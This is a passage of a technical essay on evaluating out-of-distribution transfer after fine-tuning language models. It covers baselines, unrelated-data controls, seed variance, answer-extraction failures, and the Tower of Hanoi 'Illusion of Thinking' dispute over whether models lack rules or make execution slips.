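The base model should get the same prompt and worked examples as the fine-tuned model, because small models can be very sensitive to both. *Measured or Real?* (2026) reports accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, under 32 prompt settings that differed in wording, order of the options and number of examples. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-0.5B varied by 26 points, mostly because of the number of examples, while that of Qwen2.5-7B varied by 1.1 points. A tester who gave the small model a poor prompt before fine-tuning and a good one afterwards could measure a 26-point gain that the training did not cause.

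Using the same prompt for both models can also favour one of them. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Generalization Power of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 2,000 to 6,000 examples of one language task at a time. Without examples in the prompt, the base model could hardly do the writing tasks. The fine-tuned models gained little from such examples and often did worse with them. Testing both models with and without examples is therefore fairer.

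When the base model was given examples, the effect of fine-tuning on out-of-distribution (OOD) datasets depended on the task. Fine-tuning helped with detecting paraphrases and with judging whether one sentence follows from another. It made little difference to classifying reviews as positive or negative, and it made the model worse at writing summaries and questions. A comparison with the base model without examples would probably have shown gains on the writing tasks too.

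The model fine-tuned on unrelated data is needed because almost any fine-tuning changes a model's scores. It may teach the model to answer briefly or to stop at the right point. Yang and colleagues found that fine-tuning Llama-2 on 2,000 article summaries greatly improved its score on MNLI, a test of inference between sentences, while fine-tuning it on 2,000 product reviews lowered the score. For multiplication, a suitable control would be a model trained on the same number of examples in the same layout but with a different rule, such as writing the digits of two numbers in reverse order. If that model improves just as much on five-digit products, the improvement did not depend on training on multiplication.

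In reinforcement learning (RL), random rewards can serve the same purpose. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, a study of models fine-tuned to reason in Greek, RL cut the share of responses missing the requested answer line from 24% to 2.5%. With random rewards, that share stayed about the same, so the improvement came from the real reward.

The model fine-tuned on the OOD problems shows how much gain was attainable. Testers can then express transfer as a share of it:

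$$\frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\mathrm{OOD}}(\text{fine-tuned})-\mathrm{Acc}_{\mathrm{OOD}}(\text{base})}{\mathrm{Acc}_{\mathrm{OOD}}(\text{fine-tuned on OOD})-\mathrm{Acc}_{\mathrm{OOD}}(\text{base})}$$

If the model fine-tuned on five-digit products does no better than the one fine-tuned on shorter products, a low score reflects the difficulty of the problems rather than a failure to transfer. The tall block towers showed this pattern.

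### Why one OOD test is not enough

In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) tested whether success on one out-of-distribution dataset predicts success on another. The models had to judge whether one sentence follows from another, as "a man is playing an instrument" follows from "a man is playing a guitar". They fine-tuned seven models on up to 128 examples from either MNLI, which covers ten kinds of English, or SNLI, which is based on image captions, and tested each model on seven other datasets. All the questions had yes-or-no answers, so guessing would score 50%.

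After training on SNLI, the two largest models had these accuracies, in per cent:

| Test | OPT-30B | OLMo2-32B |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI (in-distribution) | 96.1 | 98.0 |
| MNLI | 86.0 | 84.1 |
| SciTail | 76.8 | 60.7 |
| RTE | 70.7 | 70.9 |
| HANS | 58.8 | 66.7 |
| ANLI | 53.0 | 65.4 |
| WNLI | 52.0 | 73.9 |
| PAWS | 49.7 | 69.6 |

OPT-30B appears to generalise well if tested only on MNLI, but not at all if tested only on PAWS. The choice of test also affects which model looks better, since OPT-30B is 16 points ahead on SciTail and 20 points behind on PAWS.

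PAWS pairs sentences that share most of their words but may differ in meaning, such as "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog". A model that predicts yes whenever two sentences share many words could do well on ordinary pairs and fail on PAWS. But PAWS was built for detecting paraphrases, which differs slightly from inference, so part of the failure may come from the change of task. Models can learn the dataset, since Llama-2-7B reached 93.2% in experiments by Yang and colleagues after fine-tuning on 4,000 PAWS examples, about 30 times as many as OPT-30B had from SNLI.

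OPT-30B scored 89.0% on MNLI after training on MNLI itself, only three points more than after training on SNLI. If the untuned model would have scored 50%, training on SNLI raised its score by 36 points, compared with 39 for training on MNLI.

Comparing scores across tests does not settle whether the tests measure the same thing, because accuracy on all of them tends to rise as a model learns the task. Boglioni and colleagues therefore removed the part of each OOD score that in-distribution accuracy predicts. At every checkpoint $t$ of a training run, they measured the in-distribution score $s_t^{\mathrm{ind}}$ and the score $s_t^{d}$ on each OOD dataset $d$. They fitted a curve $f^d$ that predicts the second from the first, and kept the difference:

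$$e_t^{d}=s_t^{d}-f^{d}(s_t^{\mathrm{ind}})$$

The partial correlation between two datasets is the ordinary correlation between their differences:

$$\rho^{d_1,d_2}=\mathrm{corr}(e^{d_1},e^{d_2})$$

Suppose checkpoints with 80% in-distribution accuracy usually score 65% on one dataset and 60% on another. If one of these checkpoints scores 70% and 64%, it is five points higher than usual on the first dataset and four points higher on the second. The partial correlation is positive if checkpoints that score higher than usual for their in-distribution accuracy on one dataset usually do so on the other.

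The correlations followed no stable pattern. The same two datasets could have a strong positive correlation for one model and a negative one for another, and the correlations did not get stronger with larger models or with a particular training set. Therefore, after controlling for in-distribution accuracy, a good result on one OOD test did not reliably predict good results on the others.

But this evidence covers only one task, three runs per setting and at most 128 training examples, so it may not hold for fine-tuning on a million examples. Random error in the scores also pulls correlations towards zero, which could hide a real pattern. The table of accuracies still shows that a single OOD test can mislead. For multiplication, a tester would need at least one test for each kind of novelty the claim covers, such as longer numbers, new combinations of carries and new wording.

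### Checkpoints, seeds and problem sizes

The accuracies in the table come from whichever checkpoint had the best in-distribution score. OLMo2's OOD accuracy was fairly steady during training, but OPT's swung up and down, so a neighbouring checkpoint could have given a different result for OPT. Other studies found that OOD accuracy peaked early and then declined, or dipped and then recovered. Plotting OOD accuracy over the whole run shows these changes, which can't be seen from a final score.

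The highest score on the curve is usually an overestimate, because with many checkpoints some will score well by luck. Testers can avoid this by choosing the checkpoint on one set of OOD problems and reporting its score on a fresh set from the same generator.

A second training run may also give a different result. In the Greek study, the researchers trained one configuration three times and changed only the random seed, which sets some of the starting parameters and the order of the examples. The scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a range of 7.7 points, which was larger than any effect of data or training recipe they had measured. In the lowest-scoring run, 41% of the responses lacked the requested answer line, compared with 10% and 3% in the others.

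The number of runs needed depends on the size of the effect. To have a 90% chance of detecting a difference $\Delta$ at the usual 5% significance level, each of the two configurations needs about

$$n\gtrsim 2\left(\frac{(1.96+1.28)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

runs, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs. With $\sigma=4.4$, as in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, a difference of 6.3 points needs about 11 runs per configuration and one of 3.2 points about 40. A difference of 25 points would show up in a single run of each. But three runs give only a rough idea of $\sigma$. If the scores are normally distributed, the true value could lie anywhere from about 2 to 28 points.

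Published error bars often leave out variation between training runs. Hou and colleagues report that their best mixture of demonstrations scored 44.4 on general reasoning and RL scored 43.8, with standard errors of about 0.4 each. The 0.6-point gap is about one standard error of the difference, so it could easily be chance. They acknowledge that their standard errors cover only the choice of test questions. Including differences between training runs would make the errors larger.

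Even a single trained model can score differently each time it is tested if it samples its answers at random. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) ran nine models 20 times each on mathematics tests and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. The variation was greatest on the smallest tests. AIME24 has only 30 questions, so one more correct answer raises the score by about three points. Averaging many attempts at each problem reduces this noise but cannot replace extra training runs.

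An average over problem sizes can hide a failure. A model that solves every product up to five digits and none from six to ten has the same average as one that solves half the products at every length. Separate scores for each length show the difference, and can also be compared with the decline that occasional slips would cause. Suppose a model gets 99% of three-digit by three-digit products right, each of which takes nine one-digit multiplications. If its error rate per multiplication stays the same on longer problems, and the additions are ignored, it should get about 97% of five-digit products right, 89% of ten-digit ones and 64% of 20-digit ones. A score far below these figures means that something other than occasional slips is causing errors.

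### Answers that the scorer cannot read

A grading program usually has to find a model's answer before marking it. *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (2025) notes that a single model may put its answer in a box, write out the text of an option or give the option's letter, and that no fixed rule covers every format. *Right Answer, Wrong Score* (2025) shows that different extraction methods, including human reading, can give the same model different scores.

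A failure of this kind probably explains the very low MMLU-Pro scores in the study by Hou and colleagues. The base model scored 9.2% and the RL-trained model 45.7%, but three of the models trained on demonstrations scored between 0.7% and 1.2%. Guessing among up to ten options would score at least 10%, so if the readable answers were at least as accurate as guesses, at most about 11% of these three models' responses contained a readable answer.

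One possible cause is the answer format. The RL training prompt asked for the final answer in a box, and a model that had learned this format from demonstrations would fail under a rule that looks for "the answer is (C)". Long solutions may also have hit a token limit before reaching an answer. Reading a few dozen responses would show which happened.

The problem affects the main comparison in that study. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with one solution per problem from Qwen3-14B averaged 34.9 over the twelve benchmarks, 8.9 points below RL. MMLU-Pro and its variant MMLU-Pro+, on which the SFT model scored 0.8%, account for 6.3 of those points. On the other ten benchmarks, RL led by only 3.0 points, 44.7 to 41.7.

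The base model's 9.2% may be too low as well. Hou and colleagues tested all their models with a chat format, although Qwen2.5-7B had not been trained as a chat model. According to *Chat Templates*, a guide to the lm-evaluation-harness software they used, such formats are for chat and instruction-tuned models. Another Qwen2.5 base model scored over 20 points higher on MATH-500 without its chat format. Part of RL's 36.5-point gain on MMLU-Pro may therefore come from learning to answer in the expected form.

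Strozzi (2026), in *Procedural-Skill SFT Across Capacity Tiers*, measured how much the scoring method can change the result. The training set had 353 demonstrations, and the test had 200 short reasoning tasks, such as recognising a fallacy. In most tasks, the original scoring looked for a line beginning "ANSWER:". Under this scoring, the four-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 went from 0% before fine-tuning to 88.0% afterwards when the prompt included a procedure for the task. When a language model judged every response instead, the scores were 84.0% and 98.5%, which reduced the gain from 88 points to 14.5.

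The missing answer line cannot fully explain the zero, because the untuned model also failed the 33 of 200 tasks that the original scoring already sent to the language-model judge. A difference in software may have contributed, since Strozzi found that one had made the smallest model score too low in an early test.

Stronger models also lose points when their responses don't follow the required format. *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026) reports that, in a contest on linguistic puzzles, light clean-up of the responses raised one Claude Opus score from 61.0 to 75.1 and a GLM-5.2 score from 30.5 to 45.0. Scores did not change for runs that already followed the format.

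To separate a model's ability to solve problems from its ability to follow the answer format, testers can prompt the base model until it reliably uses the required format, or mark all models with a more tolerant scorer. Adding an example to the prompt helps, as *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) found with Llama models on bar-exam questions. Any scorer needs checking by hand. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) checked 500 responses this way and found that its program had extracted 98.7% of the answers correctly.

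Testers also have to decide how to treat unreadable responses. The bar-exam study counted them as wrong, while the basic-mathematics study left them out. Suppose a model gives a readable answer to 60% of the problems and gets half of those right. Its accuracy is 30% by the first rule and 50% by the second. Reporting the share of unreadable responses next to the accuracy lets readers calculate both figures.

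### Consistency across attempts and versions

A model that solves 97% of problems on a single attempt may still be unreliable on any particular problem. If its errors were independent, it would succeed on four attempts in a row only 89% of the time. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured reliability in *Humanity's First Exam* with 544 questions that most people find easy, grouped into families of four similar ones. For one question, the model has to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them.

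The five best of 18 models got 96–98% of the questions right on a single attempt. Their average was 85.8% when they had to be right consistently, across repeated attempts and all the versions of a question (its "family"). All five solved every family at least once, so they were able to solve them all but did not do so reliably. Across the 18 models, the gap between solving a family at least once and solving it consistently ranged from 7.6 points for the most reliable model to 80.1 for the least. Each family was based on a question that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four attempts, so the gaps are probably larger than they would be on ordinary easy questions.

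For multiplication, a family could consist of 749 × 458, 458 × 749, the same product in words and a question about crates of eggs. A model that gets only the first one right may have recalled the answer or may depend on the format. But consistency alone is not enough. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) gives examples of a model that was consistently wrong on altered versions of a problem and one that got the original right but gave varying answers to the altered versions. Average accuracy can also stay the same while individual results change. In *Measured or Real?*, Qwen2.5-7B's average hardly depended on the prompt, but results from one prompt setting measured the difficulty of individual questions with a reliability of only 0.65 out of 1.

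### An invented example

The following numbers are made up. A team fine-tunes a model on a million three-digit products and tests it on 400 five-digit products and 400 word problems with three-digit numbers. The accuracies, in per cent, are:

| Model | Five-digit products | Word problems |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10 | 10 |
| Fine-tuned on a million unrelated examples | 11 | 14 |
| Fine-tuned on three-digit products | 12 | 35 |
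| Fine-tuned on problems like those in the test | 60 | 97 |

If two models have accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$ on $n$ problems each, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

For five-digit products, the rise from 10% to 12% has a standard error of about 2.2 points. The 95% interval runs from about −2.3 to 6.3 points, so the test does not show transfer, but it cannot rule out a small gain. The model trained on five-digit products reached 60%, so there was plenty of room to improve. Detecting a true gain of two points with 90% probability would take about 5,100 problems per model, which a program can easily generate.

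On word problems, the score rose from 10% to 35%. This rise has a standard error of about 2.8 points and an interval from about 19.5 to 30.5 points, which is clear evidence of a gain. Unrelated training raised the score by four points, so about 21 of the 25 points seem to come from the multiplication examples. The full 25-point gain is 29% of what was attainable. If training runs varied about as much as in the Greek study, adding that standard deviation of 4.4 points would raise the standard error to only about 5.2 points, and the result would still hold.

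The formula assumes that the two models' results are independent. If both models answer the same problems, a paired test is more sensitive because it uses only the problems that exactly one model solved. Suppose the fine-tuned model solved 12 five-digit products that the base model missed, and missed 4 that the base model solved. The standard error of the two-point rise is then about 1.0 points instead of 2.2. But a split at least as uneven as 12 to 4 would still occur by chance about 8% of the time, so the evidence for transfer remains weak.

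### A protocol

1. Before training, write down the rule, the kinds of novelty to test, the scoring method and the smallest gain that would matter.
2. Generate a separate test for each kind of novelty, with several problem sizes and enough problems to detect that gain. Check them for duplicates in the training data.
3. Test the base model with the prompts, examples and token limit that the fine-tuned model will get, and try both models with and without examples.
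4. Fine-tune on the task data with at least three random seeds. Fine-tune a control on the same amount of unrelated data and, if the budget allows, another model on each OOD distribution.
5. Measure in-distribution and OOD accuracy throughout training. Choose the checkpoint on one set of OOD problems and keep the final test problems for the end.
6. Read a sample of responses from every model. Count the unreadable and cut-off ones, and fix the scorer or the prompt if these differ much between models or if a score is below chance.
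7. Report each test and problem size separately, with the gain over the base model and over the control, the share of the attainable gain, the uncertainty from both problems and seeds, and the share of problems that the model solves in every version.

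## What a pass or a failure shows

Suppose a fine-tuned model solves 99% of five-digit products and 20% of ten-digit ones, on fresh problems and with proper baselines. A common argument concludes that it has not learned to multiply:

1. A model that had learned the rule would answer every problem in the problem space correctly.
2. This model answers some of them wrongly.
3. Therefore, it has not learned the rule.

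Dziri and colleagues held models to nearly this standard. They looked for "full mastery", meaning 100% accuracy both inside and outside the training distribution, and noted that GPT-4 makes many errors when multiplying three-digit numbers, while people can do it after learning the basic rules. *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, makes a similar case for a wider audience. It uses a series of classic puzzles to argue that even reasoning models fail to reason reliably beyond their training distribution.

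The conclusion follows from the premises, but the opening premise is false of people.

### People and computers that know the rule

Multiplying two ten-digit numbers on paper takes 100 one-digit multiplications, plus the additions. Someone who slips once in 200 multiplications would get about 39% of these products wrong, even with perfect addition. We would still say that this person knows long multiplication, because they can explain the method and can usually find the mistake if they check.

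Computers designed to multiply have limits too, as the rounded answer key in *LLM Mental Math* showed. Some language models ran out of tokens on Mohsenvand's 20-digit products. A tokeniser may also merge several digits into one token, so the model must recover them before applying a rule. Finite precision can make it hard for a model to pick out one position among thousands.

A better premise is that a model that has learned the rule would answer correctly whenever it had enough tokens, could read the digits and made no slips. But these exceptions could excuse almost any failure, so anyone who relies on one should show that it explains the errors. For example, raising the token limit should remove failures caused by the limit, and putting spaces between the digits should reduce failures caused by tokenisation.

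*Planning with Transformers* (2026) describes a check of this kind on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the solver moves a stack of disks to another peg, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. A trained transformer averaged 92% on puzzles with 1 to 15 disks. Most failures came from arithmetic on numbers and tokens that were missing from its training data, and handling the arithmetic separately eliminated them, so they were poor evidence against its planning ability.

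### Telling slips from a missing rule

Several checks help to separate the two explanations:

| Check | Slips while carrying out a known rule | Missing or partial rule |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the same problem | Errors in different places, so a majority vote helps | The same error again, so a vote doesn't help |
| Compare kinds of step | Similar error rates on similar steps | Errors concentrated on one kind, such as large carries |
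| Increase the size | Accuracy falls as the error rate on short problems predicts | Accuracy falls much faster |
| Put the rule in the prompt | Little change | Large improvement |
| Ask for each step separately | Nearly every step right | Some kinds of step still wrong |

GPT-3's accuracy on larger products fell too suddenly for a steady rate of slips to explain, so its results fit the right-hand column. With the better premise, the argument from failure works at least against the claim that GPT-3 had learned a method for numbers of any length.

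Other cases are harder to classify, as a dispute that began in June 2025 shows.

### The Illusion of Thinking

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models on four puzzles of adjustable size. The Tower of Hanoi with $n$ disks takes at least $2^n-1$ moves. In Checker Jumping, $n$ red and $n$ blue checkers swap sides by sliding and jumping, which takes at least $(n+1)^2-1$ moves. In River Crossing, $n$ actors and their $n$ agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be near another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. Blocks World requires rearranging stacks of blocks.

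The models were not fine-tuned on these puzzles for the study, so it did not measure transfer, but it used the same argument from failure. The models had to list every move, and a simulator checked the list. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 could use up to 64,000 tokens per attempt.

Once the puzzles passed a certain size, every model's accuracy fell to nearly zero. On the Tower of Hanoi, this began at seven or eight disks. Near that size, the models also wrote less reasoning, although they had tokens left. Supplying the algorithm in the prompt did not help on the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping. The Apple team concluded that the models had failed to develop generalisable problem-solving abilities for planning.

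Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment drafted largely by the AI model Claude Opus, raised three objections:

- **Unsolvable puzzles.** Some River Crossing puzzles had six or more pairs and a boat for three, a combination with no solution, and the models still scored zero on them.
- **Output limits.** A list of moves takes about ten tokens per move, so 64,000 tokens leave room for only about 12 disks. Models also sometimes cut the list short on purpose and said so.
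- **The answer format.** Several models could write a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, though Lawsen ran too few trials for firm statistics.

Shojaee and colleagues responded in a later version of their paper by limiting River Crossing to fewer than six pairs and dropping Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. They also pointed out that the models mostly failed River Crossing from three pairs onwards, and the three-pair puzzle takes only 11 moves to solve.

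The output limit cannot explain the failures at eight disks, where the full list of moves takes only about 2,600 tokens. Lawsen concedes in a corrected version that the collapse comes well before the limit, and suggests that the models ended their answers early. But with eight disks the first wrong move typically came after about 40 of the 255 moves, and shortening the list would not cause a wrong move. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) reports tests with up to eight disks in which no output was truncated. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, and it still struggled at around eight disks.

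The programs show that the models could state the rule, or at least recall a well-known textbook solution, but not that they could carry it out for 255 moves. Shojaee and colleagues tested the models with the algorithm in the prompt, which should have helped if the models were missing the rule. It didn't, which also suggests that carrying out the rule was the problem.

### Whether the collapse came from slips

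On the Tower of Hanoi, a constant error rate can look like a sudden collapse, because each extra disk doubles the number of moves. If 1% of moves go wrong, a model succeeds 73% of the time with five disks, 28% with seven, 8% with eight and 0.6% with nine. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, found sharp drops on nine puzzles in models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. They interpret a sharp drop as a sign of heuristics and a gradual one as a sign of genuine algorithmic reasoning. That test does not work for the Tower of Hanoi, because their own formula for a constant error rate predicts a sharp drop there.

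However, a constant error rate per move doesn't fit Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results. It was nearly perfect with five disks, which take 31 moves. If "nearly perfect" means 97%, its error rate was about 0.1% per move, and at that rate it should have solved 78% of the eight-disk puzzles. Its error rate per move must have risen with the number of disks. Random sampling was probably not the cause, because DeepSeek-R1's accuracy still collapsed at eight disks when it always chose the most probable token.

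One reason may be that mistakes lead to more mistakes. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word at a time and asked for the running total. The prompt supplied the plan and the facts. Without written reasoning, Qwen3-32B was almost always right on the first word but made an error within 15 words in more than half of the runs. When the researchers put wrong totals into the conversation history, later answers got worse, even in very large models. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not have this problem.

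In a single response, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The gap seems to be one of reliability, since GPT-5 is unlikely to have a rule of addition that Gemini lacks.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, avoided long contexts altogether. They had GPT-4.1-mini, a small model that does not reason at length, solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Each move was a separate request containing the strategy, the current position and the previous move. The system repeated each request until one answer was three votes ahead. If $p$ is the chance that a single answer is right and the wrong answers all agree, the chance of getting all $s$ moves right with a lead of $k$ votes is

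$$\left(1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k\right)^{-s}$$

With an error rate of 1 in 1,000 and a lead of three votes, the chance of making every move correctly is about 99.9%. Without voting, it would be practically zero. The system made every move correctly.

Voting works only if errors vary between attempts. In two runs on the same 10,000 moves, the model got no move wrong in both runs. If each run had about ten errors, a fixed gap in its method would have produced up to ten repeats. As the number of disks grew, the error rate stayed about the same, so the increase in Claude's error rate may have come from the long context rather than the larger puzzle. But Meyerson and colleagues supplied the rule and asked for only one move and the resulting position at a time, so their result does not show that the model could find the rule or follow it through a long solution of its own.

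The results for Checker Jumping are less clear. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) also supplied the strategy and asked for one move at a time. Models made almost no errors on most moves but got a few wrong more than half the time, so voting selected the wrong answer on those few. With voting, GPT-5.2 solved the puzzle with 16 checkers of each colour in 96% of runs, but never solved it with 15.

Repeated errors of this kind do not prove that a model is missing a rule. Different models failed on different moves, and GPT-5.2 solved the 15-checker puzzle every time when the system could also have it predict eight moves ahead. It could evidently work out the difficult moves but often failed when given them in isolation.

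Execution errors may not explain failures in puzzles where the model has to find the plan itself. *SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) found that performance on simplified Sokoban puzzles declined once solutions took more than 25 moves, and that giving models planning tools helped only modestly. In the original dispute, failure on the 11-move River Crossing puzzle is better evidence that a model lacks a method than failure on the Tower of Hanoi, because such a short solution leaves few chances for errors to accumulate.

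### From a pass to a learned rule

The converse argument is that a model without the rule would fail the test, so a model that passes must have the rule. But a pass rules out only the shortcuts that would fail the test, so the argument works only if every shortcut would fail it. For example, BERT did well on logic problems from the two samplers it had trained on, but it fell close to chance on the deepest problems after a slight change to one of the samplers.

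The Tower of Hanoi is a weak test of transfer because it has one standard starting position for each number of disks, so 25 attempts with ten disks all repeat the same problem. A model could pass by recalling a published list of moves. A better test would start from a random one of the 59,049 (3¹⁰) legal arrangements of ten disks.

Large problems can also be easy. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved River Crossing with 100 pairs and a boat for four, yet did worst with five pairs and a boat for three. With room for four, one pair can take the others across one pair at a time, returning for the next. This short routine works for any number of pairs, though 100 pairs need 197 crossings. The pass shows that the model can find and repeat the routine, which doesn't work with a smaller boat.

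The number of test problems also limits the conclusion. A model that solves 20 out of 20 randomly chosen 20-digit products could still fail on up to about 14% of such products, at 95% confidence. Its errors might be concentrated on rare patterns, such as very long chains of carries. But the pass does rule out a method that works only for short numbers, and it rules out a lookup table, because a useful share of 20-digit products is too many to store.

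### Looking inside the network

No test can cover infinitely many problems, so researchers also look in a network's internal values for the procedure it uses to solve them. Nanda and colleagues found such a procedure for clock arithmetic, and Bai and colleagues found the running sums of long multiplication in a network that had learned to multiply. These findings can show that a network uses a general method, and researchers can use them to predict which problems it will get wrong.

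A value that researchers can read from a network may play no part in its answer. When Dalton replaced the carries that a classifier could read from a language model, most of the answers did not change as expected. Interventions like this are better evidence of what a model uses than readable values are, although a failed one may only mean that the model also stores the information elsewhere.

A correct mechanism may also stop working on longer inputs. The network that Bai and colleagues examined had only multiplied four-digit numbers, and their findings don't guarantee that it would pick out the right digits in 20-digit numbers. Finally, outsiders often have no access to a model's internals. Shojaee and colleagues had none for the closed models they tested.

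Correctness can be proved when a task breaks into a finite number of local steps, as in Mohsenvand's multiplication system, but the proof covers the model and the surrounding program together. No comparable proof exists for a language model that manages its own long series of intermediate steps.

### Whether the data taught the skill or drew it out

A model that has the rule after fine-tuning may not have learned it from the dataset, because the base model may already have had the skill and rarely used it. Transfer, as a gain over the base model, includes both learning a new skill and using an existing one more often. The difference matters when choosing the size of a dataset, because a few examples may be enough for a model that can already multiply but may do nothing for one that can't.

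Two studies suggest that a small dataset can be enough to bring out mathematical reasoning. *s1* (2025) describes fine-tuning on 1,000 examples selected from 59,000. *LIMO* (2025) proposes that if a model has already gained the knowledge it needs in pretraining, a few carefully built demonstrations can bring out sophisticated reasoning.

Some results from Ren and colleagues support this idea. Training on Countdown, which teaches no geometry or algebra, raised their Qwen3 model's score on the 2024 AIME contest by 27 points. Training on mathematics problems with short written solutions raised it by 2.3 points. The mathematical knowledge behind the larger gain must have come mostly from pretraining, but it is less clear whether the habits of checking and backtracking did too.

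There are several objections to treating a small dataset as proof that the skill was already there:

- A thousand examples can contain a lot of information. If each solution has 5,000 tokens, the set has five million. One page of a textbook can teach long multiplication to someone who knows the times tables.
- Choosing the best 1,000 examples from 59,000 draws on the larger set, so the model benefits from more data than it sees.
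- The *LIMO* hypothesis needs separate evidence that the base model had the knowledge. If the only evidence is that fine-tuning worked, the reasoning is circular.
- Fine-tuning may have drawn out memorised answers to public test problems rather than a skill.

Both explanations can also be partly true. A base model may already be able to multiply one-digit numbers and carry, but learn from the dataset how to combine these steps.

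*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) argues that accuracy and loss curves do not cleanly separate drawing out from teaching, and proposes measuring how much information a model absorbs from its training data. Let $p_{i-1}$ be the model just before it trains on example $i$, and $p_{\text{final}}$ the model at the end. The excess description length is

$$\sum_i -\log_2 p_{i-1}(y_i\mid x_i)\;-\;\sum_i -\log_2 p_{\text{final}}(y_i\mid x_i)$$

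The first sum is the number of bits needed to encode the answers while the model is learning, and the second is the number needed after it has finished learning. Suppose a model can already multiply and needs ten examples to pick up the answer format, with each answer taking 20 extra bits to encode. The total is 200 extra bits. A model that has to learn the method might need 10 extra bits per answer for 10,000 examples, or 100,000 bits. A large total wouldn't prove that the model had learned the method, because memorising answers or learning a new writing style also adds to the total.

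A simpler check is to give the base model many attempts at each problem. A base model that gets a multiplication problem right 1% of the time has a 95% chance of solving it at least once in 300 attempts, but is extremely unlikely to guess a ten-digit answer by luck. Shojaee and colleagues similarly compared reasoning models with their standard counterparts, giving both the same total number of tokens. On MATH-500, the standard models solved about as many problems at least once as the reasoning models did. On medium-sized puzzles the reasoning models stayed ahead, so their extra training seems to have added something there that repeated attempts could not. If a base model never succeeds, it may still have the skill but need a better prompt.

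Researchers could test whether fine-tuning teaches a skill or draws out an existing one by changing the pretraining data. They would train two base models on the same text, except that one corpus would contain no multiplication beyond single digits. They would then fine-tune both on 1,000, 10,000 and up to a million short products, and test them on longer ones. If 1,000 examples were enough only for the model that had seen multi-digit multiplication in pretraining, that would show that the small dataset drew out an existing skill. If the other model caught up after a million examples, that would show that the large dataset can teach the skill.

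Fine-tuning one existing model would take less compute than pretraining two. The model would be fine-tuned on ordinary multiplication and on an invented operation that uses the same written method but a scrambled times table, which the prompt would supply. If the invented operation needed far more examples than multiplication, the base model probably already knew much of what it needed for multiplication. But scrambling the table also removes useful regularities, such as 3 × 4 equalling 4 × 3, so the invented operation might be harder to learn even for a model that had never seen either operation.
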